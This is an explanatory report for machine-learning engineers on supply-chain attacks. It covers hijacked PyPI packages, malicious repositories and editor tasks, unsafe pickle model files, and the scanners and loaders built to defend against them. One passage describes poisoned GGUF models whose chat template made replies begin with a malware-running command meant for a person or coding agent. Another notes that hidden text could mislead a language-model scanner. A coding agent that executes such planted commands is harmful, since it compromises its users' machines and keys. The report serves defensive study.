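The compromised lightning releases, 2.6.2 and 2.6.3, appeared on 30 April. *PyTorch Lightning 2.6.2 / 2.6.3 Compromised on PyPI* (NewMaxx, 2026) reports that three security companies confirmed the malware that day and that PyPI quarantined the whole project, including its clean versions. Lightning's own advisory, in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), confirms the compromise, which OSV rates critical. This case is more relevant than litellm to engineers who train models, because Lightning is designed to organise training code.

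Xinference, a tool for running models on one's own servers, had three malicious releases in April. OSV's *Malicious code in xinference (PyPI)* (2026) describes an intruder whose proposed code change stole secrets from the project's automated build machine before the releases appeared. The code resembled TeamPCP's, but *TeamPCP strikes again* (Satou, 2026) reports that the group denied involvement and blamed a copycat.

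### Testing the defences

A lock file lists exact package versions with their checksums, which are short codes computed from each file's contents. If the contents change, so does the checksum. A cooldown makes the installer refuse anything published in the last few days. The table shows how well each would have protected an engineer who had set it up before the attack.

| Case | How long the bad version was available | Existing lock file | Three-day cooldown |
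|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, 2022 | About five days | Blocks it | Blocks it for the first three days only |
| litellm, March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| litellm, October 2026 | 1 hour 43 minutes on PyPI | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| lightning, April 2026 | Less than a day | Blocks it | Blocks it |

Lock files work well against all four attacks because each relied on the installer choosing something new. The fixed version provides more of the protection than the checksum does. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook points out that the March files were real PyPI uploads with valid checksums, so a check against PyPI's own record would have passed. PyPI warns that pip's "freeze" command, which many engineers use to save a list of packages, records versions without checksums and so doesn't produce a lock file.

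A lock file helps only if it already exists. Someone who starts a project or updates its lock file gets whatever new versions the index offers at the time. If that happens during an attack, the lock file records the malicious version, and every colleague who installs from it gets that version too, at least until the index removes the files. Machine-learning engineers start projects often, and much of the research code they try has no lock file. A library author's lock file doesn't protect the library's users either, because their installers read only the published version ranges.

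A cooldown covers new projects as well. PyPI recommends setting it for the whole machine, so that it applies every time the installer runs. A machine-wide cooldown should have stopped the background install that affected McMahon, who wasn't choosing versions. Cooldowns are weaker against lookalike packages, which can sit unnoticed for weeks, and they work only if the package index provides each file's upload time. They also don't cover Docker images, which people download by other means.

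A private mirror is a company's own copy of the packages its engineers may install. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook suggests holding new versions back for seven days, which creates a cooldown that doesn't depend on each engineer remembering to switch it on. A week would have been long enough to block the malicious torchtriton too. Without a delay, a mirror that fetches packages on request would have passed on the bad litellm, and might have kept serving its saved copy after PyPI removed the original. A company should also make the mirror the only index its installers use. Using it alongside PyPI allows the same kind of attack as torchtriton, because a stranger can register one of the company's internal package names on PyPI with a higher version number.

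### Whether waiting does more harm than good

A cooldown also delays security fixes, and this delay may be growing more dangerous. LiteLLM (2026) argues that attackers with AI agents can now turn a published fix into a working attack before users have had time to upgrade. The company plans a private registry that offers fixes for the worst flaws before their public release. For a litellm server open to the internet, waiting three extra days for a fix could do serious harm.

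This is a good reason to make exceptions, which the tools already allow. PyPI notes that Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the cooldown for security fixes by default, and an engineer can lift it by hand for a single package. The exception should depend on a published advisory that names the fixed version, because an intruder can write "urgent security fix" in the release notes of a hijacked package. Most engineers are also probably too far behind on updates for three days to matter, since Liu and colleagues found known flaws in three-quarters of the package lists they examined.

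A more awkward problem for machine learning is that a newly released model may need a library version published the same morning. An engineer who wants to try the model will lift the cooldown, and it is much better to lift it for that one package than to turn it off entirely and forget to turn it back on.

The other worry is that if everyone waits, nobody will install the malware and find it. The March attack gives this some support, since a victim whose laptop crashed made the decisive discovery. Xinference's maintainers also withdrew their bad releases after users reported suspicious behaviour. If those users had all waited three days, the reports might have come three days later.

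However, scanners can flag a malicious package without a victim's report. Sonatype says its tools flagged the March versions of litellm within seconds of publication. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, and PyPI still took two and a half hours to act, so early detection mainly helped Sonatype's customers. PyPI can also quarantine a package automatically once trusted researchers have reported it, as it did when intruders hijacked telnyx, another Python package, in the same campaign. That quarantine came 3 hours 42 minutes after the upload, over an hour slower than litellm's. In October, LiteLLM spotted its own bad release in about 80 minutes.

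Users are also unlikely to all wait before installing a new release, given how many installs took the newest litellm within hours. Attackers may adapt by writing malware that stays inactive for a week. This would defeat a cooldown that relied on victims' complaints, but scanners would have that week to inspect the code. A company that doesn't want to rely on crashes on other people's machines to reveal malware can first install new releases on an isolated machine that holds no keys, and watch what they do.

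## Research code, notebooks and model repositories that are run before they are read

Lock files and cooldowns work on packages that come from an index, but engineers also copy whole repositories from GitHub and Hugging Face, usually taking whatever version is there that day. Reading a stranger's project properly before running it can take hours, and several common tools start running the code while the engineer is still looking through it.

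### Where reading ends and running begins

A program reads a file when it treats the contents as data to copy, search or display, and runs the file when it follows instructions in it, whether or not the engineer intended that. If an editor follows a stranger's instructions while the engineer is looking for the README, the stranger's code has run with all of the engineer's permissions.

Theia IDE's developers also distinguish between browsing code and running it. Users of the free code editor can browse an unfamiliar folder as much as they want, but tasks, debugging, extensions and AI tools can all end up running code from it.

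Many Python projects include a setup script called setup.py, which gives the project's name, version and required packages. The file is a program that Python has to run to get this information, though it is easy to mistake for a harmless list. *ForceMemo* (Sharma, 2026) describes a test in which the security company StepSecurity ran a setup script that an intruder had infected, requesting only the project's version number. The script printed the right number, and within 24 seconds it had also downloaded and unpacked the software that the malware needed for its next stage.

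Opening a terminal in a project's folder can also run the project's code. According to *Workspace Trust*, the manual page for a safety feature in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor, some command-line shells automatically run scripts they find in the current folder. Snyk's *Visual Studio Code workspace trust* warns that the company's security scanner may call pip to find out which packages a project needs, and that this can run code from the project.

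### Editor tasks that start by themselves

Visual Studio Code (VS Code) lets a project include tasks, which are commands that the editor runs for the user. Typical tasks check the code's style, build the program or test it (GitLab, 2026). The project's author defines them in a settings folder that comes with every copy of the repository, and can set a task to start whenever someone opens the project. An attacker's task can therefore run once an engineer copies the repository, opens it in VS Code and agrees to trust the folder, all of which are ordinary actions.

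Microsoft (2026) found several repositories that did this, and the fake recruiters of UNK_DeadDrop used the same method. VS Code prompted their targets to choose whether to trust the folder, but Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Use Fake Coding Tasks to Steal Crypto* reports that Cursor, a rival editor, ran the task without a prompt. Versions of Theia before 1.69.0 could also run such tasks without permission, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Arbitrary Command Execution via Untrusted Workspace Task Definitions*.

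Since June 2026, VS Code has opened new folders in Restricted Mode, which blocks tasks, terminals, debugging, AI agents and many extensions until the user decides to trust the folder (GitHub, 2026). Previously, the editor asked users whether they trusted the code's authors, because it cannot tell whether code is malicious, as Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust* (2021) explains. Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code Team Member Blames User Trust Decisions in Repo-Based Attacks* (2026) quotes a member of the team who doubted in February 2026 that VS Code would ever open every folder in Restricted Mode, because this would confuse people. Zed, another editor, also opens new projects in a restricted mode.

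This helps anyone who only wants to look at a project. It helps Ruth less, because she copies a paper's repository to run it. Restricted Mode blocks the terminal and debugger she needs, so she will probably trust the folder within minutes, without having looked at its tasks. Once she does, the project's settings are also a danger, because some of them determine which program the editor starts when it checks the code, and a malicious project can substitute its own program.

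Trust also covers subfolders, so if Ruth ever trusted the folder where she keeps all her projects, VS Code will trust every repository she later copies into it. The VS Code manual suggests keeping unfamiliar repositories in a separate folder. It also warns that Restricted Mode cannot stop a malicious extension, because the extension can ignore it.

### Notebook files and notebook servers

Jupyter displays a notebook without running it. The reader then presses one button to run a single block of code or another to run them all. Running one block at a time gives the reader a chance to look at each, but later blocks usually depend on earlier ones, and in a long notebook it is tempting to run everything at once, as Ruth did.

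Notebooks can also look safer than they are. The file stores the results of an earlier run, so the reader sees sensible charts before running anything, but the code now in the file may not have produced them. Authors can collapse code blocks so that only the results show. Even a notebook that seems to be about plotting can install packages or pass commands to the operating system.

A notebook server, the program that runs the code, is exposed to anyone who can reach it over a network, even if every notebook on it is harmless. Engineers often start a server on a remote GPU machine and connect to it from a laptop, and the easiest way to connect may be to leave the server open.

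A flaw in marimo, a newer alternative to Jupyter, allowed anyone who could reach its server to run commands there without logging in. The server includes a terminal that users can open in the browser. On 8 April 2026 marimo's developers disclosed that the server checked logins on its other connections but not on the terminal's. Marimo's *Security Release CWE-306 Remote Code Execution via Terminal WebSocket Authentication Bypass* lists versions up to 0.22.5 as affected on default installations, and asks anyone with a public server to upgrade to 0.23.0. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-407* (2026), switching on marimo's login requirement did not protect the terminal.

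The security company Sysdig set up decoy servers with the flaw. According to its report *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026), the first attacker got in 9 hours and 41 minutes after the disclosure, although nobody had published a working attack. In a later session, the same attacker took less than three minutes to read a settings file containing fake Amazon keys and look for login keys to other machines.

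Sysdig's observation is good evidence that attackers read advisories for obscure software, but weak evidence of how many people they harmed. Another 125 internet addresses probed the decoys in the first 12 hours, but none used the flaw. Marimo users needed to install the update quickly or, better, keep the server off the public internet; reading every notebook carefully would not have protected them.

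### Model repositories that bring their own code

Most models don't need their own code, because the loading library can already build them from the weights and a settings file. If a new design uses calculations that the library lacks, the model's developers can put Python files next to the weights.

To load such a model, the engineer gives the library, usually Hugging Face's transformers, the model's name. The library downloads a settings file that lists the Python files defining the model. If the engineer has switched on the trust_remote_code option, the library downloads and imports those files, which runs their code before the model has produced anything. If the option is off, the library prompts for permission or stops with an error. The error message includes the option's name, so an engineer in a hurry knows how to switch it on.

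Siddiq and colleagues examined four model-sharing platforms besides Hugging Face. They found 6,165 repositories with custom loading code on OpenCSG and 3,193 on ModelScope. All 42 repositories on the two smallest platforms, OpenMMLab and PyTorch Hub, rely on such code. The researchers put the total across all five platforms at about 45,000, though their counts add up to 46,097. The number of different models is probably lower, since OpenCSG copied thousands of repositories from elsewhere in 2024.

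The researchers then searched the repositories for signs of malware, using 7,657 published signatures, which are patterns found in known malicious programs. On Hugging Face, 2,562 repositories matched at least one, but 83% of the matches were for a harmless 3D file format. The next most common were for code that checks whether it is running on a virtual machine. Siddiq and colleagues don't regard these matches as clear evidence of malware. This is mildly reassuring, but signatures mostly catch malware that someone has already studied, and the sample would not include repositories that a platform had already removed.

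Siddiq and colleagues also looked for careless programming in the 67,009 Python files that could run during loading. Three scanners each flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the Hugging Face repositories. Many of the findings are trivial. One scanner mostly flagged a common way of checking for mistakes. Another raised over 34,000 warnings that someone could guess a secret by timing how long the program takes to check it. Siddiq and colleagues take these as a sign of poor security habits, but many may be false alarms, because scanners often recognise secrets by names such as "token", and in language-model code a token is usually a piece of text.

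The study's most useful results for engineers come from 612 online discussions about the trust option. Many developers wrongly believed that it only let the library read a model's description. Others confused it with choosing a fixed revision, meaning one saved version of the repository. The trust option lets the repository's code run, while a fixed revision makes sure the same code runs every time. An engineer who has read the Python files therefore needs to load that same revision. The researchers found the discussions by searching for the option's name, so the sample probably overrepresents people who had trouble with it and can't show how common the misunderstandings are.

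As of October 2025, none of the five platforms fully isolated a model's code from the rest of the user's machine. Hugging Face automatically scanned uploads and showed warnings. OpenMMLab's maintainers reviewed contributions by hand, which is manageable with 16 repositories but not with two million.

### Careless code and malicious code

Unlike malicious code, which is written to do harm, careless code works as its author intended but gives someone else a chance to misuse it. An engineer who runs a careless project on their own data may never have a problem.

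Rani and Rossow (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, scanned 1,388 artifacts, the code that researchers release with their papers, from four leading security conferences between 2023 and 2025. The scanners reported 132,431 possible problems in total. They flagged unsafe deserialization, the weakness that makes pickle dangerous, in 611 artifacts (44%).

The researchers reviewed 250 of these findings, five from each of the 50 most widespread types. They judged 138 to be false alarms and 112, or 44.8%, to be relevant to security. Only 10 of the 112, or 4% of all those reviewed, were plausible risks, in which an outsider's input could reach the dangerous code in realistic use. The other 102 were suggestions for making the code more robust. The 4% figure can't be applied to all 132,431 findings, because the sample gave rare and common types equal weight.

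One of the risky projects checks specification files. To save time, it stores its results in a pickle file together with a checksum. On the next run, it loads the file before comparing the checksum, so the check comes too late to stop any code in the file from running. Research groups routinely share such specifications, so a stranger could pass one on with a harmful results file next to it. Another project stored its results in much the same way, but the researchers counted it as low risk because nothing in normal use loaded them.

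These artifacts come from security papers, not machine-learning papers. Security researchers should know more than most about unsafe code, so machine-learning code could well be worse, but the study did not test this. Some security artifacts also contain dangerous code on purpose, to demonstrate attacks. Rani and Rossow did not look for authors who meant to harm their users, so their results don't show how often that happens.

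### Hijacked and impersonated repositories

Engineers who run only code from researchers they know could still have run malware from a campaign in March 2026, which produced the infected setup script that StepSecurity tested. Intruders used malicious editor extensions to steal developers' GitHub tokens, took over hundreds of accounts and added the same malware to hundreds of Python projects. One project contained the code for a paper at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Some projects had not changed since 2017 or 2019, so their owners may have stopped paying attention to them.

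The intruders took the latest genuine change to each project, added their malware and replaced the original with the altered version. They kept the author's name, the description and the original date. Only a second date, which records when someone last rewrote the change, revealed the tampering. They most often put the malware in the project's main program, which anyone trying to reproduce a paper's results would run. Sharma thinks they were probably trying to steal cryptocurrency and saved passwords.

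Plone, an open-source system for running websites, had a similar problem in January. In a message published by Openwall, Plone's maintainers say someone used a former contributor's account to overwrite parts of the project with what looked like malicious code. They noticed because GitHub had automatically added notes about the overwriting to some proposed changes. A small research group might not have had any proposed changes open, and so might not have noticed.

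Engineers can protect themselves against a later takeover of a repository by recording its commit hash, a code computed from the project's contents and history that identifies one exact state of it. If an engineer's colleagues have read and used a particular state, she can fetch that state by its hash, and an intruder's replacement will have a different hash.

GitHub forwards visitors from a renamed repository's old address to its new one, unless someone else registers the old account name and creates a repository with the old project name. The link in the paper then leads to a stranger's code, and the author can't correct it in copies of the paper that people have already downloaded. GitHub blocks the reuse of some heavily copied projects' names, but the code for an ordinary paper may not be popular enough to qualify. A commit hash helps here too, because the stranger's repository either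 lacks that commit or contains an exact copy of it.

Attackers can also publish a copy of a repository at a different address. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and hides personal information in text. By 7 May a fake version from another account was among the top trending repositories on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a page copied almost word for word from OpenAI's, except that its instructions told users to download the repository and run a script. The script printed fake training results while it fetched an infostealer, malware that copies passwords, cookies and keys and sends them to the attacker. The trust_remote_code setting didn't affect the attack, because users ran the script themselves.

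The infostealer worked only on Windows. On Mac and Linux, the script ran but silently failed to start the next stage. An engineer who tried it on a Linux GPU server was therefore compromised, since the intruder's code ran, but suffered no harm. Hugging Face has since disabled the repository, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026).

### Why peer review and stars don't vouch for safety

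Many peer reviewers never run a paper's code. Some conferences have a separate committee that checks whether the code works and reproduces the paper's results, but Rani and Rossow point out that this does not guarantee security. The committee examines the code only once, while the repository can change for years afterwards. The ICLR paper's reviewers could not have caught malware that an intruder added long after they had finished.

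Stars on GitHub show that people liked a project at some point. They remain after an intruder takes it over, and they are little evidence that anyone read the code carefully. The GitHub projects that Rani and Rossow studied averaged 127 stars. Attackers can also fake popularity. The false Privacy Filter collected 667 likes and about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer found that 657 of the accounts that liked it had names that followed one of two formulaic patterns, and considers both numbers almost certainly inflated.

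Hugging Face's verified badges are better evidence because they confirm which organisation an account belongs to. Someone who checked for OpenAI's badge would have spotted the fake. But as Siddiq and colleagues note, a badge is not a security audit, and it would not protect users if an intruder stole the organisation's login.

### How much the lack of known cases matters

Malicious paper repositories hardly ever appear in public incident reports. The ICLR project had 34 stars, and the intruders probably infected it only because they had its owner's login, since they also infected other projects in the same account. Neither study identified a researcher who had planted malware in the code for their own paper. Fake coding tests from recruiters are much better documented.

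Part of the reason may be that few people look. Several security companies watch new packages on PyPI, but nobody seems to do the same for papers' repositories. An attack through a project with a few dozen users may also go unreported, because someone whose password is stolen in June has little reason to suspect code they ran in March. Still, if crude malware were common in model repositories, Siddiq and colleagues would probably have found clear examples among the 46,000 they searched.

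Any single paper's repository is very unlikely to be malicious, and the packages it installs are probably a bigger danger than its authors. But some engineers try several new repositories a week, for years, on laptops that hold their company's cloud keys. They can't realistically read all that code, so they need a precaution that doesn't depend on spotting a malicious repository.

### Disposable containers

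A container gives a group of programs their own view of a machine's files and running processes. A disposable container starts from a standard image, runs the stranger's code and then disappears, along with everything the code changed inside it. By default the code cannot read the engineer's home folder, including any cloud keys, browser passwords or private projects stored there.

Engineers often lose some of this protection by mounting a folder, which makes a folder on the real machine available inside the container. They do this because it is the quickest way to supply the data, models and sometimes a token that the code needs. The table lists common examples, including one specific to Docker, the best-known container software.

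| What the engineer shares | Why | What outside code can then do |
|---|---|---|
| The home folder | It holds datasets and settings | Read the keys stored there and change files that run when the engineer next logs in |
| The project folder, with permission to change it | To edit the code outside and run it inside | Add an editor task or alter a script that the engineer later runs outside |
| Hugging Face's download folder | To avoid downloading models again | Read the access token, which is in the same folder by default |
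| A token in an environment variable | To fetch a private model | Read the token and send it away |
| Docker's control socket | To start other containers | Start a container that can change the whole machine |

If code in a container can change a mounted folder, the damage can outlast the container. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attack in which someone alters the saved copy of a model's code. The changed code then runs the next time the user loads the model, even though the original online is clean. Mounting the folder as read-only lets code in the container read the files but not alter them.

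Containers can normally use the network, so code that finds no keys can still send out the dataset it is supposed to process, or contact poorly protected services inside the company. Containers also share the host's kernel, the core of the operating system, so a flaw in the kernel can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel and is a stronger barrier, but giving it access to a GPU takes more work.

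VS Code automatically trusts a running Docker container when a user attaches to it. Its manual justifies this by describing containers as managed environments that users should already trust. An engineer who uses a container because they don't trust the code therefore loses Restricted Mode when it would be useful.

Ruth could install the paper's packages in a container that has network access but no private data or keys. She could then save it as an image and start a new container from that image with the network off, the model and dataset mounted read-only, and a single empty folder for the results. She should save the results as text, tables or images, because a pickle file could contain instructions, written by the stranger's code, that run when she opens it outside the container.

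## Model files that can run code when loaded

A results file could run code when Ruth opens it because a pickle file is a small program. Python's loader carries out the program's instructions in order, and the user gets the object they build, such as a table of results or a complete model.

### A pickle that takes a square root

The loader keeps a stack, a pile of values that instructions add to and take from. Most instructions only add a number or a piece of text, or gather several values into a list. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) count 68 kinds of instruction and identify six that can lead to a file running code. Some of the six fetch a function by name from any library on the machine, and others call a function already on the stack.

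The table follows a harmless file whose loading does nothing except calculate a square root.

| Instruction in the file | Values on the stack afterwards |
|---|---|
| Fetch the function sqrt from Python's math library | sqrt |
| Add the number 16 | sqrt, 16 |
| Pack the number up as the function's input | sqrt, (16) |
| Call the function and replace both items with the result | 4.0 |
| Stop and give the top item to the user's program | none |

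The user's program receives 4.0, just as it would from a file that stored the number itself. A malicious file works the same way, but it fetches a function that can start other programs or open private files.

Pickle allows these calls because programmers can define new kinds of object, and the loader can't know in advance how to rebuild them all. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a library that keeps a model's weights in a separate file. When the library saves a model, it puts the name of its file-reading function in the pickle, and the loader calls that function to get the weights back. Python's documentation warns that loading an untrusted pickle can run arbitrary code, as *Beyond F1* (2026) notes, but PyTorch and several other machine-learning libraries adopted the format. Engineers may not notice that they are using it, because PyTorch normally puts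 the pickle inside a zip archive with a name ending in .pt, .pth or .bin.

### Why checking the loaded object is too late

Once a program has loaded a model, it is too late to check that the file contains only weights, because the loader has already made every call in the file. A malicious file can call a function, discard the result and then build a working model that would pass any such check. The research project that compared a checksum only after loading its saved results had the same problem.

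A pickle can run code even if loading it fails with an error. The security company ReversingLabs created a pickle that would write a short text file when loaded, then damaged the pickle near its end. The loader carried out the instructions that came before the damaged part, so it wrote the text file to disk before it failed.

Kellas and colleagues point out that a pickle can also replace one of the model's own functions, so that the attacker's code starts later, when the engineer first uses the model.

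### Safetensors, a format with nothing to run

The simplest solution is a file format that contains no instructions, such as safetensors, which Hugging Face released in September 2022. According to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026), a safetensors file consists of a header of at most 100 megabytes, which describes each tensor (a block of numbers), followed by the numbers themselves. The loader only has to copy the numbers into memory, and nothing in the file can make it call a function. Safetensors is now the default format for sharing models on Hugging Face, and its developers are working with the PyTorch team to build it into PyTorch.

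However, custom Python files in the same repository can do harm even when the weights are in safetensors format. The repository may also contain pickle files. Kellas and colleagues found that developers who convert a model often keep the old pickle version for people who still need it. Hugging Face's transformers library also saves training settings as a pickle, and the researchers saw such files alongside models adapted from Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1, whose makers released the originals as safetensors. An engineer who wants only the weights can skip these files.

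Formats other than pickle can also carry code. Siddiq and colleagues cite an official advisory about Keras, another machine-learning library, whose models can include layers made of program code. They conclude that any format that mixes data with executable logic has this problem.

Even a format that stores weights as plain data can be part of an attack. One example is GGUF, a popular format for running language models on one's own computer. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face found five malicious GGUF models. Two had Windows malware attached after the weights. *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) explains that the software that runs the model never reads that part of the file. The attacker later changed the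 chat template, a small script in the file that prepares each prompt, so that the model began every reply with a command for unpacking and running the malware. Loading the file was still harmless, because the malware ran only if a person or a coding agent ran the command.

The "victims" in Düzgün's title are 2,428 downloads of the five models. The attacker added the command to those two models only on 26 November, the day before Düzgün published, so most people who downloaded them probably got a version that would never have suggested it.

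### PyTorch's weights-only mode

Engineers still have to open many pickle files, and PyTorch's weights-only mode makes this much safer. It replaces Python's loader with a stricter one that accepts only a short list of types and functions, roughly those a plain collection of weights needs, and stops with an error at anything else. The mode first appeared in late 2022 and became the default in version 2.6, which PyTorch (2025) announced on 29 January 2025.

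The change broke some existing code. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki warned that the new default would reject files that store a whole model object. Users would also have to approve extra types for files containing NumPy arrays, another common way of storing numbers. The error message should tell users which types to approve, but turning the mode off takes less thought.

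Sometimes a library turns off weights-only mode for its users. The language-processing library flair does this because its models need functions that are not on PyTorch's list. An engineer who uses flair with an up-to-date copy of PyTorch therefore loads strangers' pickle files without protection and may never see the setting. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 of the most popular Hugging Face repositories that offered only pickle files. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed something not on the list. People had downloaded these repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Speech researchers like Ruth also have trouble with weights-only mode when they use PyAnnote, a popular audio library. The mode refused all 14 PyAnnote models that Kellas and colleagues tested.

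Approving extra types takes some judgement. Many image-recognition models in the YOLO family need getattr, a Python function that retrieves a named part of an object. The models use it harmlessly, but an attacker could use it to retrieve something dangerous, so approving it weakens the protection for every file the program loads afterwards.

Researchers have also found flaws in the mode itself. *CVE-2025-32434*, by metriclogic26, reports that in April 2025 Ji'an Zhou showed that a malicious file could run code in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier even with the mode on. BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10. The flaw endangered users who had turned the mode on by hand in an older version and relied on it to open strangers' files. Updating to version 2.6 fixed it.

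A second flaw, made public in January 2026 and fixed in version 2.10.0, let a malicious file corrupt the program's memory and possibly run code. The GCVE (2026) entry includes an official assessment, made three days after publication, that records no known attacks. However, Debian's *CVE-2026-24747* lists the PyTorch packages in two releases of that operating system as vulnerable, including one based on version 2.6.0. The safer default is therefore not enough, and engineers should check that they have at least version 2.10.0.

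Weights-only mode may have further gaps. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) reports that one of its attacks also gets past this mode. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026), written three months later, says that nobody has found a harmful way to combine the functions on PyTorch's list of allowed functions, so researchers don't seem to agree on how strong the list is. In ordinary use the list does well, and it blocked all 84 malicious files that Kellas and colleagues tried.

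### What scanners look for

A scanner reads a pickle's instructions without running them and usually reports which functions the file would fetch. Hugging Face runs several scanners on uploaded files and shows the results on the model's page. Some scanners flag files that use any function on a forbidden list, while others flag files that use any function missing from a permitted list. Hugging Face's own scanner, PickleScan, combines the two approaches.

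A list of forbidden functions is hard to complete because a file doesn't have to name a dangerous function directly. Python has only a few functions that run commands, which are easy to list. But many functions in thousands of libraries pass their input to one of these as part of ordinary tasks, so a file can get the same result by calling a function with a harmless-looking name. An attacker needs only one function that the list omits, so the scanner's developers would have to find them all and check again whenever a library changed.

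A list of permitted functions avoids this problem but raises many false alarms, because different libraries legitimately need different functions. Both kinds of scanner also have to find the pickle before they can check it. Machine-learning libraries open many archive and compression formats, and a scanner that unpacks a file differently from the library may miss instructions that the library will execute.

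In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2026) measured these gaps. They traced the code of five machine-learning frameworks from the public loading functions to the points where a pickle is run, and found 22 separate routes, 19 of which existing scanners missed entirely. They also found nine ways to make a scanner stop with an error, seven of which worked on every scanner they tested. By combining automatic code analysis with a language model, they found 133 library functions that a malicious file could misuse. The best scanner missed 89% of them.

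The researchers designed the attacks behind those percentages to avoid detection, whereas much of the malware people actually upload is crude. They reported their findings to the tools' developers and received $12,000 in rewards, so the developers have probably closed some of the gaps. But the developers can only add the functions they now know about, and the next release of any large library may bring new ones.

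### Tests of better loaders and scanners

Kellas and colleagues designed PickleBall to replace the single list of permitted functions with one for each library. It analyses a library's source code to work out which types and functions a genuine model from that library could need, then blocks everything else during loading. If a file refers to a blocked type or function, PickleBall substitutes an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the model uses it. This lets it open files that contain, for example, leftover training records not needed to run the model.

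The researchers tested PickleBall and three other tools on 252 harmless models and 84 malicious ones.

| Tool | How it works | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Searches the file for forbidden functions | 9 | 16 |
| ModelTracer | Loads the file and watches what it does | 40 | 0 |
| Weights-only mode | Allows PyTorch's short list | 0 | 95 |
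| PickleBall | Allows a list made for each library | 0 | 51 |

PickleBall took a median of 14 seconds to work out the list for each library, and it slowed loading only slightly. Its main drawback is that it blocked a fifth of the harmless models, including 36 of the 51 from the current YOLO library. The researchers also had to edit some libraries by hand before the tool could analyse them. And PickleBall doesn't prevent a file from misusing the functions on its list, though the researchers knew of no attack that did so.

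SafePickle, by Ohayon and colleagues, counts how often each kind of instruction appears in a file, ignoring the functions' names, and uses machine learning to classify the file as malicious or safe from those proportions. They trained and tested it on 727 files from Hugging Face, 79 of them malicious. Its best version had an F1 score of 90.01%, compared with at most 62.75% for existing scanners. The F1 score is high only if a tool catches most malicious files and most of its alarms are correct. SafePickle also caught all nine of the evasive files that its developers recreated from Liu and Meng's work.

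SafePickle did less well on unfamiliar files. On PickleBall's collection, the same version caught 93% of the malicious files but wrongly flagged almost 40% of the harmless ones. Its F1 score of 81.22% was better than PickleBall's 76.09% but lower than the 86.79% of PickleScan, the ordinary list-based scanner. Yet PickleScan had flagged every harmless file in SafePickle's own collection. A scanner's score evidently depends a great deal on which harmless files the researchers choose, so engineers can't rely on a single figure to predict how well a scanner will work on their own models.

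Even deciding which files are malicious can be difficult. Qin and colleagues reused PickleBall's collection and found that one of the models labeled malicious was harmless. Their own scanner, DITTO, follows a pickle's instructions without making the dangerous calls, then uses a language model to check whether each function's use makes sense for rebuilding a model. It caught all 92 malicious files in their test and wrongly flagged about seven of 959 harmless ones. With a different language model, it missed 24 of the 92. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might hide text in a file to mislead the language model, although their one attempt to do this failed.

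### How many popular models still use pickle

In the latest count, Qin and colleagues looked at 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 that had over 1,000 downloads a month. Of these, 929 (9.3%), including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, contained pickle-based model files. The most popular file had 7.2 million downloads a month.

In March 2025 Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in 44.9% of popular repositories. That figure covers repositories of any age, while the 9.3% covers only new ones, so the two don't show a fall over the year. Pickle does seem to be getting less common in new models, but engineers keep using old models for years, so the share among all popular repositories is probably still well above 9.3%. *PickleFuzzer* (2026) cites research showing that monthly downloads of repositories with pickle models rose from 500 million to 2.1 billion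 in the two years to March 2025. Many of those repositories also offer safetensors, so the number of people who loaded a pickle is lower.

Hugging Face's scanners had labelled 2,998 of the new pickle files "caution" and 21 "unsafe". Qin and colleagues inspected all 21 "unsafe" files and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that needed getattr.

Frequent false alarms may help explain why developers use flagged models anyway, since a developer who has seen several has some reason to ignore the next warning, even if it is real. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that, of 16,977 Hugging Face models flagged in a security company's database, 3,757 (22.1%) were used in at least one public GitHub project. The common patterns of code that used these models included no attempt to verify where a file came from or to make it safe before loading.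 The paper calls the models vulnerable, but a flag doesn't show that anyone put malware in them.

### Attacks that people have found

ReversingLabs found two malicious PyTorch models on Hugging Face in January 2025. Each contained a reverse shell, a program that connects to an attacker's computer and lets the attacker give commands. Hugging Face's scanner had not marked the models as unsafe because the files broke off soon after the malicious code, and the scanner failed to report dangerous functions in damaged files. Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and fixed the scanner.

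These two models probably didn't harm anyone. Their creator had compressed them in an unusual way, so PyTorch's normal loading function couldn't open them, and neither had a name that would attract someone looking for a real model. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a proof of concept for testing the method.

In another case, in May 2025, the attackers clearly meant to steal data. ReversingLabs found three packages on PyPI that posed as tools for using Alibaba's AI services. Two of them contained a PyTorch model file with an infostealer inside. JFrog's *Malicious AI Models Hit PyPI* (2025) independently describes the same attack. The malware sent out the user's name, the machine's network address and the settings file for Git, the program that tracks changes to code. It also looked up the user's organisation in the settings of a Chinese video-meeting app, so the targets were probably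 developers in China. ReversingLabs estimates that the packages were downloaded about 1,600 times in the day or less that they were available.

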